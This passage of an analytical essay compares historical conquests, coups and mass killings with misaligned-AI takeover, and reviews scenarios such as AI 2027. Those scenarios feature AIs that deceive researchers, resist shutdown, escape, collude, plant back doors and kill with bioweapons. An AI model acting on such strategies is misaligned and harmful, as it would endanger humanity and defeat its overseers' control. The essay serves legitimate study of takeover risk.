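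A deal with a misaligned AI may be useful only for a short time. Alexa Pan, in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, argues that if AI improves very quickly, it could go from too weak for its developers to need a deal to too strong to accept anything they could offer. Companies also have no authority to promise resources on behalf of future humanity. Pan therefore prefers deals that both sides can complete and check soon.

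Human promises to AIs may be less credible than Davidson suggested. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* gives one reason they may be hard to believe, which is that developers control much of what an AI sees. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes changing what an AI would accept, by training it to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. A misaligned AI with this preference might accept a modest payment rather than attempt a risky rebellion. But developers would have to instil this caution in an AI whose other goals they had failed to control.

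These proposals are meant to break up a possible coalition of AIs early, while humans can still check some of what they would get in return. That makes them quite different from offering 80 per cent of the future to an AI that might win a war. Human deal-making probably has the best chance of working at this early stage.

### Who rules after a victory

A human faction that helps an AI win is safe only while the AI needs it or chooses to keep its word. Shulman thinks that human factions pursuing their own interests might do much of the subjugating of humanity, and that the AI could then subjugate them too, as Spanish conquerors did with their local allies in Mexico. The AI could no longer need an ally that was essential during the war within a few years if robots took over its factories.

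Rebelling at that point would probably be hopeless. When Patel mentioned the Taliban and the Viet Cong, who had outlasted much better-armed opponents, Shulman replied that the American army could destroy any fixed position but couldn't easily control individual people. An AI could control them by monitoring everyone through cameras and microphones, including those in their phones. If it also forced people to carry a device that could kill them, it could end a rebellion as soon as it detected one. The ally would have to secure any guarantees before the AI became that powerful.

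A human faction might also seize power with AIs that obey it, which Forethought calls an AI-enabled coup. Even dictators need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to run the government, so soldiers and officials have some power to refuse. A leader whose AIs did all this work would no longer need these people. The leader might openly control the military's AIs or have developers build secret loyalties into them. A small group might also use exclusive access to the best AI to design weapons or hack the army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

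Such a coup leaves humans in charge, so it is not a misaligned AI takeover. But human allies could be in danger too, because the new ruler could replace even the closest supporters with AIs. Forethought warns that this concentration of power could lead to atrocities. A coup in the country that leads in AI might eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world.

A human leader's coup and an AI takeover may look the same at first. Forethought thinks that if the AIs are secretly misaligned, the coup might succeed temporarily before the AIs seize power for themselves. By then the leader would have removed the human soldiers and officials who could have resisted. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AIs from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of them to stage a coup. This would also make a misaligned takeover harder, unless the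 suppliers' AIs colluded.

### Who would be likely to die

In a war between all humans and all AIs, no population would have an AI protecting it. People near data centres and power stations would be in danger from both sides. The AIs might spare some people if they still needed human workers, but they would have no political reason to favour one country over another.

A mixed alliance would probably kill more people on the opposing side at first, particularly if the AI released a disease there and gave its allies the cure. If states with a fifth of the world's population surrendered and everyone else held out, up to four-fifths of humanity could die. Many of the holdouts would probably surrender once they saw what was happening, as the AI intended. The AI's human allies could still suffer enormous losses if their enemies retaliated with nuclear weapons. After a victory, these allies would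 face the same danger as everyone else from an AI that no longer needed people.

If loyal AIs fought rogue ones, nearly all the people killed would be those the loyal AIs were trying to protect, because the rogue AIs would have no human population of their own. The rogue AIs might kill the engineers and soldiers who supported the loyal AIs, or attack whole cities to force a surrender. If the loyal side won quickly, most people could survive. A long war between evenly matched sides could kill more people than a quick defeat by an AI that was not trying to kill anyone.

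If rival AIs each had human backers, the populations on both sides would be targets, as in a war between great powers. Each AI would want to destroy the other's factories and the people who ran them. Shulman notes that rival AIs would have some reason to avoid such a war, since two that fought would weaken each other and leave a third better off. Fear of retaliation might also restrain them as long as they depended on their own side's cities.

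That restraint could disappear if an AI had a hidden facility from which it could rebuild an entire industrial economy. Shulman thinks rogue AIs with such facilities could use weapons of mass destruction against everything outside the facilities, even if their opponents did the same. The technology would have to be extremely advanced, but an AI that had it could expect to recover even if the exchange killed all its human backers.

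## What conquests, coups and mass killings in history show

People have conquered much larger societies with local help, seized governments from the inside, and killed civilians to control the survivors. Each resembles part of an AI takeover, though no AI has yet fought a war alongside human allies. The comparison is limited because the winners were human and usually needed the people they had beaten.

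### The fall of the Aztec empire

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On his way there, Cortés fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, warily let him into the city. Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and tried to govern through him.

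Cortés had no permission for any of this, and the governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men to guard Moctezuma, marched to the coast, defeated the force and recruited its survivors. By the time he returned, the capital was rising against his men. Moctezuma died during the revolt, and the Spaniards broke out at night with heavy losses. They survived largely because Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state and an old enemy of the Aztecs, took them in.

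The army that attacked Tenochtitlan in May 1521 was overwhelmingly indigenous. According to Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, so at most one soldier in 80 was Spanish. The defenders had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. All these figures are uncertain, and many surviving accounts are by Spaniards, who, as Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, wanted to present the conquest as a just war.

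Smallpox arrived in the middle of the war and killed people on both sides, because nearly everyone on both sides was indigenous. By some estimates, diseases from Europe and Africa eventually killed more than 90 per cent of the native population of the Americas, but the population did not go extinct.

Tlaxcala fared better after the victory than most. It kept its own indigenous council, and its nobles kept their rank. The Spanish Crown gave many conquered communities to individual Spaniards, who could demand tribute and labour from them, but it largely spared Tlaxcala this. Tlaxcalans also fought in later Spanish campaigns and settled land further north on favourable terms. But they lost their independence, their religion and, over the following century, most of their people. Kokotajlo first wrote that the Spanish had broken their treaties with their allies, then added that he was no longer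 sure.

The Aztec case is good evidence that an outsider with few troops can win by leading a coalition, but much weaker evidence about how an AI would treat its coalition afterwards. Spain governed Mexico from across an ocean with a small number of settlers, so it needed local nobles to collect tribute and local soldiers to conquer neighbouring peoples. Tlaxcala could bargain because it remained useful. An AI with enough robots would not need this kind of help. On the other hand, nobody in the sixteenth century understood smallpox or could stop it, whereas an AI probably could prevent an epidemic among its allies if it wanted to.

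### Pizarro and the ally who rebelled too late

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had already killed one emperor, and his son Atahualpa had just won a civil war with a brother over the succession. Pizarro said he came in peace, then ambushed Atahualpa's retinue and took him prisoner. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him. Then he allied with some of the Inca generals, took the capital and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca.

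Manco eventually escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital, and his followers began to drift away. The Spanish kept control even though they fought each other for a while, and by 1572 they had crushed the last resistance. Manco probably had his best chance at the beginning, when only a few hundred Spaniards were in the country and he was still cooperating with them.

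Companies have won wars this way too. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after the ruler's own commander, Mir Jafar, changed sides. The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne and removed him three years later.

Cortés in Mexico and Pizarro in Peru depended on local people but still massacred them. Winter's *Conquest*, an essay on the concept, uses as its main witness Bartolomé de Las Casas, a Spanish priest who wrote about the slaughter. A conqueror who needs a large workforce can kill a great many people and still have enough workers.

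### Whether the conquistadors are a precedent for AI

Kokotajlo's essay argues against the view, which he attributes to Christiano and others, that nobody can take over the world without first becoming more powerful than everyone else combined. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. In Kokotajlo's account, Cortés had better but far from godlike technology, and the rest of his advantage came from strategy and diplomacy. He knew which promises he could break. The Aztecs and Incas repeatedly misjudged what the Spanish were willing to do.

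Kokotajlo tries to separate skill from equipment by imagining that Cortés had given all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home. He doubts that these warriors would have conquered Mexico. His third example of a conqueror is Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

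Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might win without any new physical technology, using better software for flying drones, breaking into networks, analysing intelligence and writing propaganda. He suggests picturing the war as humans against other humans who have AI advisers. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge, using the people who obey them to put down the people who don't.

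The main objection to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* came from Matthew Barnett, who argued in the comments that smallpox and other infections had destroyed the societies the Spanish conquered and that Spanish skill had little to do with it. He pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, even though many African societies had no better technology than the Incas. Africans were already immune to the diseases that killed Native Americans.

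Kokotajlo argued that disease makes a small force's conquest of a much larger region only slightly less surprising. If the region was 10,000 times the size of the force and disease had cut its strength by 90 per cent, the conquerors would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times their size. Barnett replied that strength doesn't fall in proportion to population. A society that has lost nine people in ten has also lost its chain of command, and many of the survivors are sick or looking for someone to blame. If its strength fell by 99.9 per cent, the conquerors' opponent would be only ten times their size, which would make their victory much less surprising.

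The timing of the smallpox epidemic in Mexico supports Kokotajlo. It struck the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured Moctezuma and won over the Tlaxcalans, so disease can't explain how he did either. Kokotajlo also recalled that the death rate at the time was nearer half than 90 per cent, similar to that of the Black Death in Europe, and he predicted that historians would find few small bands of outsiders taking over European states after it. Barnett's argument is stronger for Peru, where the epidemic had helped cause the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption" but took it back after reading three history books. In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

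A more damaging objection is that the invaders may have had an enormous technological lead, in which case the conquests are weak evidence about an AI that is only slightly ahead. One commenter quoted a military historian who considers Native American armies to have been thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology. The historian thinks that any one of horses, steel, ocean-going ships and disciplined infantry would probably have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage, and that a Roman legion would have had many of the same strengths. The historian also thinks that no other ships in the Indian Ocean could beat Portuguese warships. Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor and said he could perhaps be persuaded that the 500 local warriors would have done just as well.

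The army that took Tenochtitlan was about as large as the one defending it, because so many local people followed a thousand Spaniards. Both sides of this argument compare 500 Spaniards with an empire of millions, which makes them look more impressive than they were. The locals followed Cortés mostly because they hated the Aztecs and thought they were using him for their own purposes. A state that joined an AI against a rival might reason the same way.

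Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success, which is doubtful. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, tried to conquer Florida in 1528. He marched inland with about 300 men, and only four survivors of the expedition reached Mexico, eight years later. The successful conquests show that a conqueror need not start out stronger than everyone else combined, but we can't infer from them how often such an attempt would succeed.

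### How often coups kill

Coups are a closer match for an AI that already works inside a government. Powell and Thyne, who maintain a dataset of coups, define them as illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove a country's leader. People who stage a coup need enough of the state to obey them, but they don't have to destroy it.

De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, collected data on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that slightly more than half killed nobody. Singh, in *Seizing Power*, offers an explanation by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to be on the side that most other officers will join. He draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts, about half of which failed.

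Most of the officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose, according to a review in War on the Rocks. They backed the side they expected to win, partly out of responsibility for their soldiers. If being on the losing side would be equally bad either way, an officer whose unit is too small to decide the outcome should join the coup as soon as he thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to succeed, even if he likes the government. Plotters therefore hurry to capture the radio station, because resisting looks pointless once everyone hears that the coup has won. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that officers don't want to sacrifice their men for a lost cause or to fire on fellow soldiers. A massacre could give undecided officers a reason to fight.

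A reviewer in Australian Outlook criticised Singh for assuming that both factions care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and beliefs. The reviewer also found the statistics less convincing than the interviews. For example, coups by senior officers succeed more often, but this may simply be because they command more troops.

The assumption is even less likely to hold for AIs. A military AI might not mind losing robots or copies of itself, and copies of the same system could predict what the others would do without a radio broadcast. But the AI might still depend on human officers, police and power-station workers, who would have to decide whether resistance was hopeless. They would be more likely to give in if the takeover already seemed complete and had killed nobody.

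De Bruin found that coups against civilian dictators are bloodier than coups against military regimes. She argues that military rulers are better at judging whether a coup will succeed, and that they have less reason to cling to power because they tend to fare better after losing it. By that logic, human leaders who expected an AI to kill them would have strong reason to keep fighting. She also found that coups by senior officers are less bloody than those by junior officers and enlisted men. An AI that a government had already put in command of its forces would resemble the senior officers. A rogue AI that had to break in from outside would be in a worse position than even the junior officers and enlisted men.

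Deaths during a takeover attempt may be a small part of the total. In Indonesia in 1965, rebel soldiers killed six generals in a coup attempt that collapsed within days. The army blamed the Communist Party, and over the following months soldiers and militias killed at least half a million people. Few deaths in a coup are therefore only modest evidence that a new regime will kill few people once it is secure.

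Failed coups can also start wars. According to *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (De Bruin, 2016), about a quarter of civil wars begin when a country's security forces split after a failed coup. The share of failed coups that lead to war is probably closer to one in eight. About 235 of the attempts in Singh's data failed, and if some 120 civil wars began in the same half-century, a quarter of those wars, or around 30, would have followed failed coups.

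Some rulers create rival armed forces to protect themselves from coups. De Bruin found that coups against these rulers are no more violent than other coups, but The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports her finding that rival forces make a coup more likely to escalate into civil war. Forethought's advice to buy military AIs from several suppliers could have the same drawback, because if one supplier's AIs rebelled, the country would have two well-armed sides.

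Greenblatt's commenters objected that coup leaders want people to rule over. A general does need subjects who pay taxes and trade, while an AI might not, which is a good reason not to expect an AI to behave like a general after it wins. The objection is weaker for the period before victory. In Singh's account, plotters avoid bloodshed because it could make the coup fail, and an AI with no use for subjects would have just as much reason to avoid failure.

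### When governments kill civilians

*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) used data on 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that governments were significantly more likely to kill civilians in large numbers in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Mass killing was much more likely still when the guerrillas had strong support from the local population or posed a major military threat. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly, but they often rely on civilians for supplies, so governments attack the civilians.

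So mass killing is often a calculated strategy, and hatred or poor discipline can't explain all of it. But these results concern when governments choose mass killing, not whether it works. Simply counting victories wouldn't show whether it works either, because regimes tend to kill on this scale when they are already in trouble. They might lose more often than other regimes even if the killing improved their chances.

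Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, avoided this problem by studying the Russian army's shelling of Chechen villages from two of its bases between 2000 and 2005. Most of the fire came from one base, whose doctrine was to shell at random times, without any sign of enemy movement, to make it dangerous for insurgents to move around. Lyall attributes most of the rest to accidents and drunken soldiers. The shells therefore hit villages almost at random, with little relation to how rebellious they were.

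Lyall recorded 159 strikes. They hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range, and he used the other 74 as a comparison group. He matched shelled villages with unshelled ones that were similar in factors such as population, poverty, altitude and earlier fighting. Then he compared the number of insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. Attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Strikes that killed more people or destroyed more property did not provoke more attacks.

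Lyall suggests two reasons. Heavy violence can drive people away and deprive insurgents of food, money and hiding places. Even light violence can turn villagers against insurgents who drew the shelling and can't protect them from it. He also thinks interviews have misled researchers, because they meet people who joined a rebellion after an atrocity but not those who considered joining and were too frightened.

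Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas (2011) reached the opposite conclusion in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*. They used American military records from 1969 that graded thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets by how firmly the government or the communist Viet Cong controlled them. They compared hamlets that American aircraft had bombed with similar ones that had not been bombed, and found, using several statistical methods, that bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong.

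Evidence from Iraq also suggests that killing civilians can backfire. Shaver and Shapiro (2017) cite an earlier study in which insurgent violence rose after Coalition forces caused civilian casualties and fell after insurgents caused them. Their explanation is that civilians choose whom to give information to, so an army that kills their neighbours gets fewer tips about where the bombs are.

Other governments have won by terrible means. Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* examines how Britain defeated the Boers in South Africa between 1899 and 1902. The British burned farms and put the families in camps, where about 28,000 Boers died, most of them children, along with many thousands of black Africans. *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, discusses a study of every civil war between 1946 and 2006. The study found that peace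 lasted longer if the government had carried out mass killing during the war, but that mass killing after the war made a return to fighting more likely.

### Why the findings conflict

| Conflict | Violence | What the researchers measured | Effect for the side using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chechnya, 2000–2005 | Artillery fire on villages | Insurgent attacks over the next 90 days | Helped |
| Vietnam, 1969 | Air raids on hamlets | Which side controlled the hamlet | Harmed |
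| Iraq | Coalition-caused civilian casualties | Later insurgent violence | Harmed |
| Civil wars, 1946–2006 | Mass killing during the war | How long the peace lasted | Helped |
| Civil wars, 1946–2006 | Mass killing after the war | How long the peace lasted | Harmed |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A village can become quiet because the insurgents have gone, or because they control it so completely that they have nobody left to attack there. Fighters who want revenge may also strike somewhere else, or wait longer than 90 days. Lyall's result could be correct even if the shelling did little to help Russia win the war. The Chechen insurgency shrank from perhaps 10,000 fighters or more to fewer than 1,000 by 2005, but the shelling may not have been the reason, since Russia also had about 80,000 soldiers there and had recruited Chechen allies.

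The strength of the insurgents matters too. Lyall expects weak groups that rely on local people to stop fighting when villagers beg them to. The Viet Cong had a large organisation and the support of North Vietnam, so they could offer frightened villagers an alternative to the government. But Lyall also describes a Vietnamese province where heavy shelling emptied the countryside and wrecked the Viet Cong's support network, because people who hated the Americans also feared them and moved to government camps.

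It is also hard to be sure that the violence caused the results. Air forces usually bomb places where the enemy is strong or gaining ground, and statistical controls can't guarantee that the government wasn't already losing control of the bombed hamlets. Shelling at random would avoid this problem, but a writer at Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, doubted that the Russian shelling was truly random.

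None of these studies tested anything like what an AI might do. The 159 strikes in Chechnya killed at least 265 people, an average of fewer than two per strike. This was small-scale terror, meant to influence the survivors. An AI that killed 90 per cent of a population wouldn't need to care much what the survivors thought. Their ability to fight would matter more than their anger, and the long peace after wartime mass killing suggests that killing can destroy that ability.

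Mass killing has sometimes helped rulers gain lasting control, and the governments that used it against guerrillas weren't simply being irrational. But it has often backfired, especially where the victims had someone strong to turn to. The best evidence for restraint concerns killing after a victory, which may give people who had stopped fighting a reason to start again.

### What would be different about an AI

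Because anyone can find a historical comparison that supports their own view, Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects many of them. They include newly dominant species, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, and known threats to human survival. In the worst case on the list, 67 per cent of a region's large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. At the other end, known threats such as asteroids and supernovas carry at most a 0.056 per cent risk of human extinction over fifty years.

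Depending on how Freitas-Groff combines the comparisons, the average chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 is between about 0.03 and 4 per cent. The average share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control is much higher, at between 16 and 26 per cent. This fits the idea that losing control is more likely than extinction. But a share of resources isn't the probability of a takeover, so dividing the extinction figure by the resource figure would not give the chance of extinction if a takeover happened. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and discusses the objection that it ends in "reference-class tennis", in which each side cites the comparison it favours. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least makes it clear which comparison someone has to rely on to reach a very high or very low number.

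The comparison with animals is grim largely because humans didn't need most of the species they wiped out. Human conquerors also differed in how much they needed the people they conquered. Spain wanted tribute and labour from the people of Mexico and Peru, so it lost some of both when they died. Settlers who wanted the land had less reason to keep its inhabitants alive. *Civilized Barbarism*, a study of 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003, raises the possibility that settlers' competition for land and labour can become "eliminationist". An AI that could replace human workers would be more like a settler than a Spanish governor. If it could also build somewhere else, such as in space, it would have less reason to fight over land.

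An AI could know far more about people than these rulers could. Armies often kill indiscriminately because they can't tell insurgents from everyone else. An AI that could watch everybody could kill or imprison only those who resisted. But it would also have one less reason for restraint, since it wouldn't need tips from civilians, who might stop giving them if it killed indiscriminately. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the AI has any use for people or cares about them at all. In the most hopeful case, good surveillance would let an AI keep control while killing far fewer people than human governments have, but the survivors would live under a permanent police state.

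An AI's speed would put both its human allies and its opponents at a disadvantage, and people fighting it would have to adapt faster than it improved. Spain took Tenochtitlan about two years after first landing, but it needed four decades to subdue Peru, and some of its opponents learned quickly. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay noted that later Inca forces, more used to horses, won more of their open battles. Japan had even longer to learn after Western warships arrived in the 1850s, and it modernised its army and economy before anyone could conquer it.

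The Spanish also remained a small minority in Mexico, so for generations they needed local officials, soldiers and farmers. This gave their ally Tlaxcala something to bargain with. An AI could copy its software in minutes, so only a shortage of machines would limit its numbers. If it began with a million robots and doubled the number every year, after 14 years it would have more robots than there are people, and its human allies would have far less bargaining power than Tlaxcala had.

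## How published takeover scenarios treat survivors and human allies

A written scenario follows one imagined takeover from beginning to end. Its author has to decide who gives the AI its factories, why nobody switches it off and what it does with people afterwards. The result can show whether a sequence of events is coherent, but not how likely it is. If a story needs ten events, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the story has an 11 per cent chance of coming true. A takeover could still be likely, since an AI that failed at one step might find another way.

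Nearly everyone dies in three of four detailed scenarios from 2025 and early 2026, and almost nobody dies in the fourth. The scenarios' authors all consider a takeover a serious danger.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and several co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025 with two endings. The "race" ending begins in autumn 2027 at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Its best AI, Agent-4, wants to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, only two months behind.

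Humans still have formal control at this point, but Agent-4 handles the company's cybersecurity and designs its own successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December, Agent-5 is advising cabinet members and military leaders. It could attempt an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it lobbies them instead. According to a footnote in AI 2027, Agent-5 is patient because starting to colonise space a few years late would lose it only a tiny fraction of the reachable universe, whereas humans, who still have nuclear weapons, might stop a hasty coup for good.

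In 2028, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own country's generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and the generals give it more control. Investors put trillions of dollars into factory zones, where people who have lost their jobs work for very high pay, taking instructions from Agent-5 through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029, both countries replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, as part of a peace treaty. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that designed it, although the public thinks it will serve both nations.

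For a while, people live extremely well. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and leaders only appear to lead. In early 2030, the robot economy runs out of room, and Consensus-1 gets permission to build in areas where people live. After about three months, it finds the remaining humans too great an obstacle and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Drones kill the few survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival", which, according to a footnote, "arguably" means only a few people died. Greenblatt would count a person as dead if nobody ever runs their copy.

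In AI 2027, nearly everyone who helps the AI does so unknowingly. The committee wants to beat China, the investors want profits and the workers want wages. Its authors think the story would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. The gradual loss of control is fairly believable because it relies mostly on people doing what they already wanted to do. But no government in the story knowingly joins the AI against other humans, so readers learn little from it about how an AI would treat an ally.

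### Whether the killing helped

Greenblatt argues in his notes for Redwood Research that the killing in AI 2027 added almost nothing to the AIs' chances of taking over. One reader replied that killing nearly everyone would usually still be the better strategy because it removes an intelligent adversary. The reader added that human dictators who commit mass murder risk sanctions, but an AI planning to take over the world doesn't need to trade with anyone.

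AI 2027 mostly supports Greenblatt. By late 2029, everyone knows that the AIs would win any fight, and the AIs have captured political institutions so thoroughly that most people wouldn't resist. Consensus-1 already has effectively all power, so the takeover is complete before the killing starts, although the killing comes in the chapter called "Takeover". People die because they are in the way of factories and solar panels. In a shorter summary of the scenario, the AI attacks once it has built enough robots, which fits the idea that an AI would wait until it no longer needed human workers.

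If the AI didn't need to kill people to win, it could have spared them without risking its control. An AI that considers a few years' delay a tiny loss could have waited to build shelters, which Greenblatt expects to take less than a year. According to another footnote, if the Earth were special to Agent-4, it could preserve the planet and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead. Greenblatt also thinks the AIs in this story could have worked out, before killing anyone, whether distant civilisations might reward them for mercy.

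Everyone dies in AI 2027 because the scenario gives the AIs no concern for people and no outside reason to spare them. If Consensus-1 had even a slight but firm wish to keep people alive, most of humanity could have survived without any change to the story's politics. AI 2027 therefore makes a much better case that people could lose control without noticing than that they would all die afterwards.

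### An AI that recruits governments

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, changes two main assumptions of AI 2027. In this scenario, two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. The two companies merge, and their AI, Elara-3, turns out to be loyal.

To prepare its escape, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then allies with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned and becomes Deep-2. When the American president orders Agent-4's shutdown, copies have already left the country. Agent-4 then releases itself on the internet and contacts political leaders in several dozen countries. It admits that they have reason not to fully trust it but argues that they should trust the United States even less, because an American superintelligence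 would dominate them. It offers them technology and military help, and tells some that it could also benefit them personally.

The United States responds by sanctioning any country that hosts Agent-4. It also offers 15 per cent of its AI computing power to countries that accept inspections, and gives its closest allies a vote on some major decisions. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. Some let Agent-4 control the targeting of drones and missiles. In others, Agent-4 hides back doors in military software. It also helps criminals and terrorists, which makes governments more willing to accept its help with law enforcement.

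These governments know they are working with Agent-4 but not what it wants. Their reasons resemble those Shulman expected of countries lagging behind in AI. This similarity isn't independent evidence, though. The scenario builds on AI 2027, whose notes refer readers to Shulman's interview with Patel for more on how an AI could direct human workers through phones and glasses.

Even with all these hosts, the two rogue AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but the United States limits its retaliation and the world war the AIs hoped for doesn't start. The two AIs then offer to leave the Earth alone if Elara-3 agrees to divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United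 States and its allies.

The rogue AIs each get seven and a half times as much from the deal as they could expect from fighting. With a 10 per cent chance of victory and the same two-to-one split between them as in the deal, fighting would give Deep-2 an expected 6.7 per cent of the universe and Agent-4 an expected 3.3 per cent.

It is harder to see why the human side gives up so much. In Fearon's bargaining model, a side with a 90 per cent chance of winning should settle for a quarter only if it expects the war itself to do it damage worth at least 65 per cent of everything at stake. That expectation isn't absurd, because the AIs have biological weapons and the war could kill a large part of humanity. Elara-3 also shares people's dislike of gambling. But the AIs together should have accepted any share above 10 per cent, so a tougher negotiator might have kept much more for the human side.

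One reader objected that the AIs would have to reveal their weapons to make the threat believable, which would spoil any surprise attack. The author replied that the AIs planned to strike immediately if there was no deal, so Elara-3 would have little time to disarm them. They would attack despite poor odds because the United States would soon leave them behind. In this story, mass killing is a desperate attempt to win, and the deal works because it removes the AIs' need to try it.

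Nearly everyone survives. The only deaths the scenario counts are four hospital patients, who die after another AI removes a safety check from medical software. The peace is still painful, because governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for a few months, the economy falls into disarray, and people live under stifling surveillance. Later, Elara-3 helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, whose leaders realise too late that their AI partners have betrayed them. People in those countries survive under an American-led world government.

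This scenario isn't a takeover by Greenblatt's definition, because a loyal AI helps people keep the Earth and a quarter of space. It therefore can't be used to estimate how many people would survive a takeover. It does show how governments could help a rogue AI gain enough power to bargain, then get nothing from the bargain.

### Two stories in which killing helps the AI win

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (February 2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer describes a more violent takeover. His AI, U3, gains control inside the company that built it while human governments still run the world. It provokes a war between the United States and China, whose armies unknowingly help it by fighting each other, and then releases biological weapons. Most of humanity dies. The survivors end up in sealed habitats, with no power over anything outside.

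The killing helps U3 much more than it helps Consensus-1, because it destroys governments that could still have fought back. In Clymer's scenario, U3 is willing to kill most people to win, but it doesn't need to kill the rest once it has won. AI 2027 treats these as a single decision.

In the story told in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which escapes and secretly gathers money, computers and human helpers. Sable can't yet run the world without people, so it doesn't kill everyone at once. It causes a pandemic that leaves the sick dependent on AI for treatment, and the shortage of healthy workers speeds up the use of robots. People give Sable more computing power because they want cures. The book's pandemic comes in several waves, according to AI in Context, which simplified this in its 40-minute video of the story.

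The pandemic kills many people and helps Sable gain control, but most of humanity is still alive when it ends. Sable later becomes far more intelligent, and its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable, killing everyone, including the people who had accepted its help. As in AI 2027, these last deaths come after the takeover, but Sable does not need to attack anyone to cause them.

| Scenario | Who holds power when mass killing begins | Who helps the AI | What the killing does | Who survives |
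|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | The AI, in all but name | Officials, investors and workers, unknowingly | Clears land after the AI has won | Nobody, apart from stored brain scans |
| Competing AIs | It never begins | More than a dozen governments that misjudge the AI's aims, and criminal groups | Serves as a threat in bargaining | Nearly everyone |
| Clymer's story | Human governments | Rival armies, unknowingly | Helps the AI win | A small minority, in sealed habitats |
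| Sable | Human governments and companies | Hired helpers and patients who need treatment | A pandemic helps the AI win, then its industry kills the rest | Nobody |

Consensus-1 waits until it can't lose, but U3 and Sable act while people can still stop them. A slight wish to keep humans alive could have changed the ending of AI 2027 or the last part of Sable's story, but it wouldn't have prevented U3's attack or Sable's pandemic.

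### The author chooses the ending

None of this shows that real AIs would make the same choices. The deal in the competing-AIs scenario could easily have collapsed, according to the scenario's author, and the AIs would then have tried to take over, leading to a world war. The author found it hard to say which outcome was more likely, and chose the peaceful one largely because it was easier to model. That choice partly explains the difference between four counted deaths and perhaps billions.

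The author also tried two other endings, which ran into problems, before settling on one that closely resembles AI 2027's other ending, in which people stay in control. The author couldn't tell whether the resemblance reflected something real or a lack of imagination. It is weak evidence that the world would go that way, because Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland helped choose many of the events.

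The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending from what seemed most plausible to them, then wrote the other ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. They also acknowledge that predicting the strategy of a very capable AI is hard, like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A weaker player may be right to expect to lose without knowing how, which is a reason to take the general danger of takeover more seriously than any particular account of a massacre.

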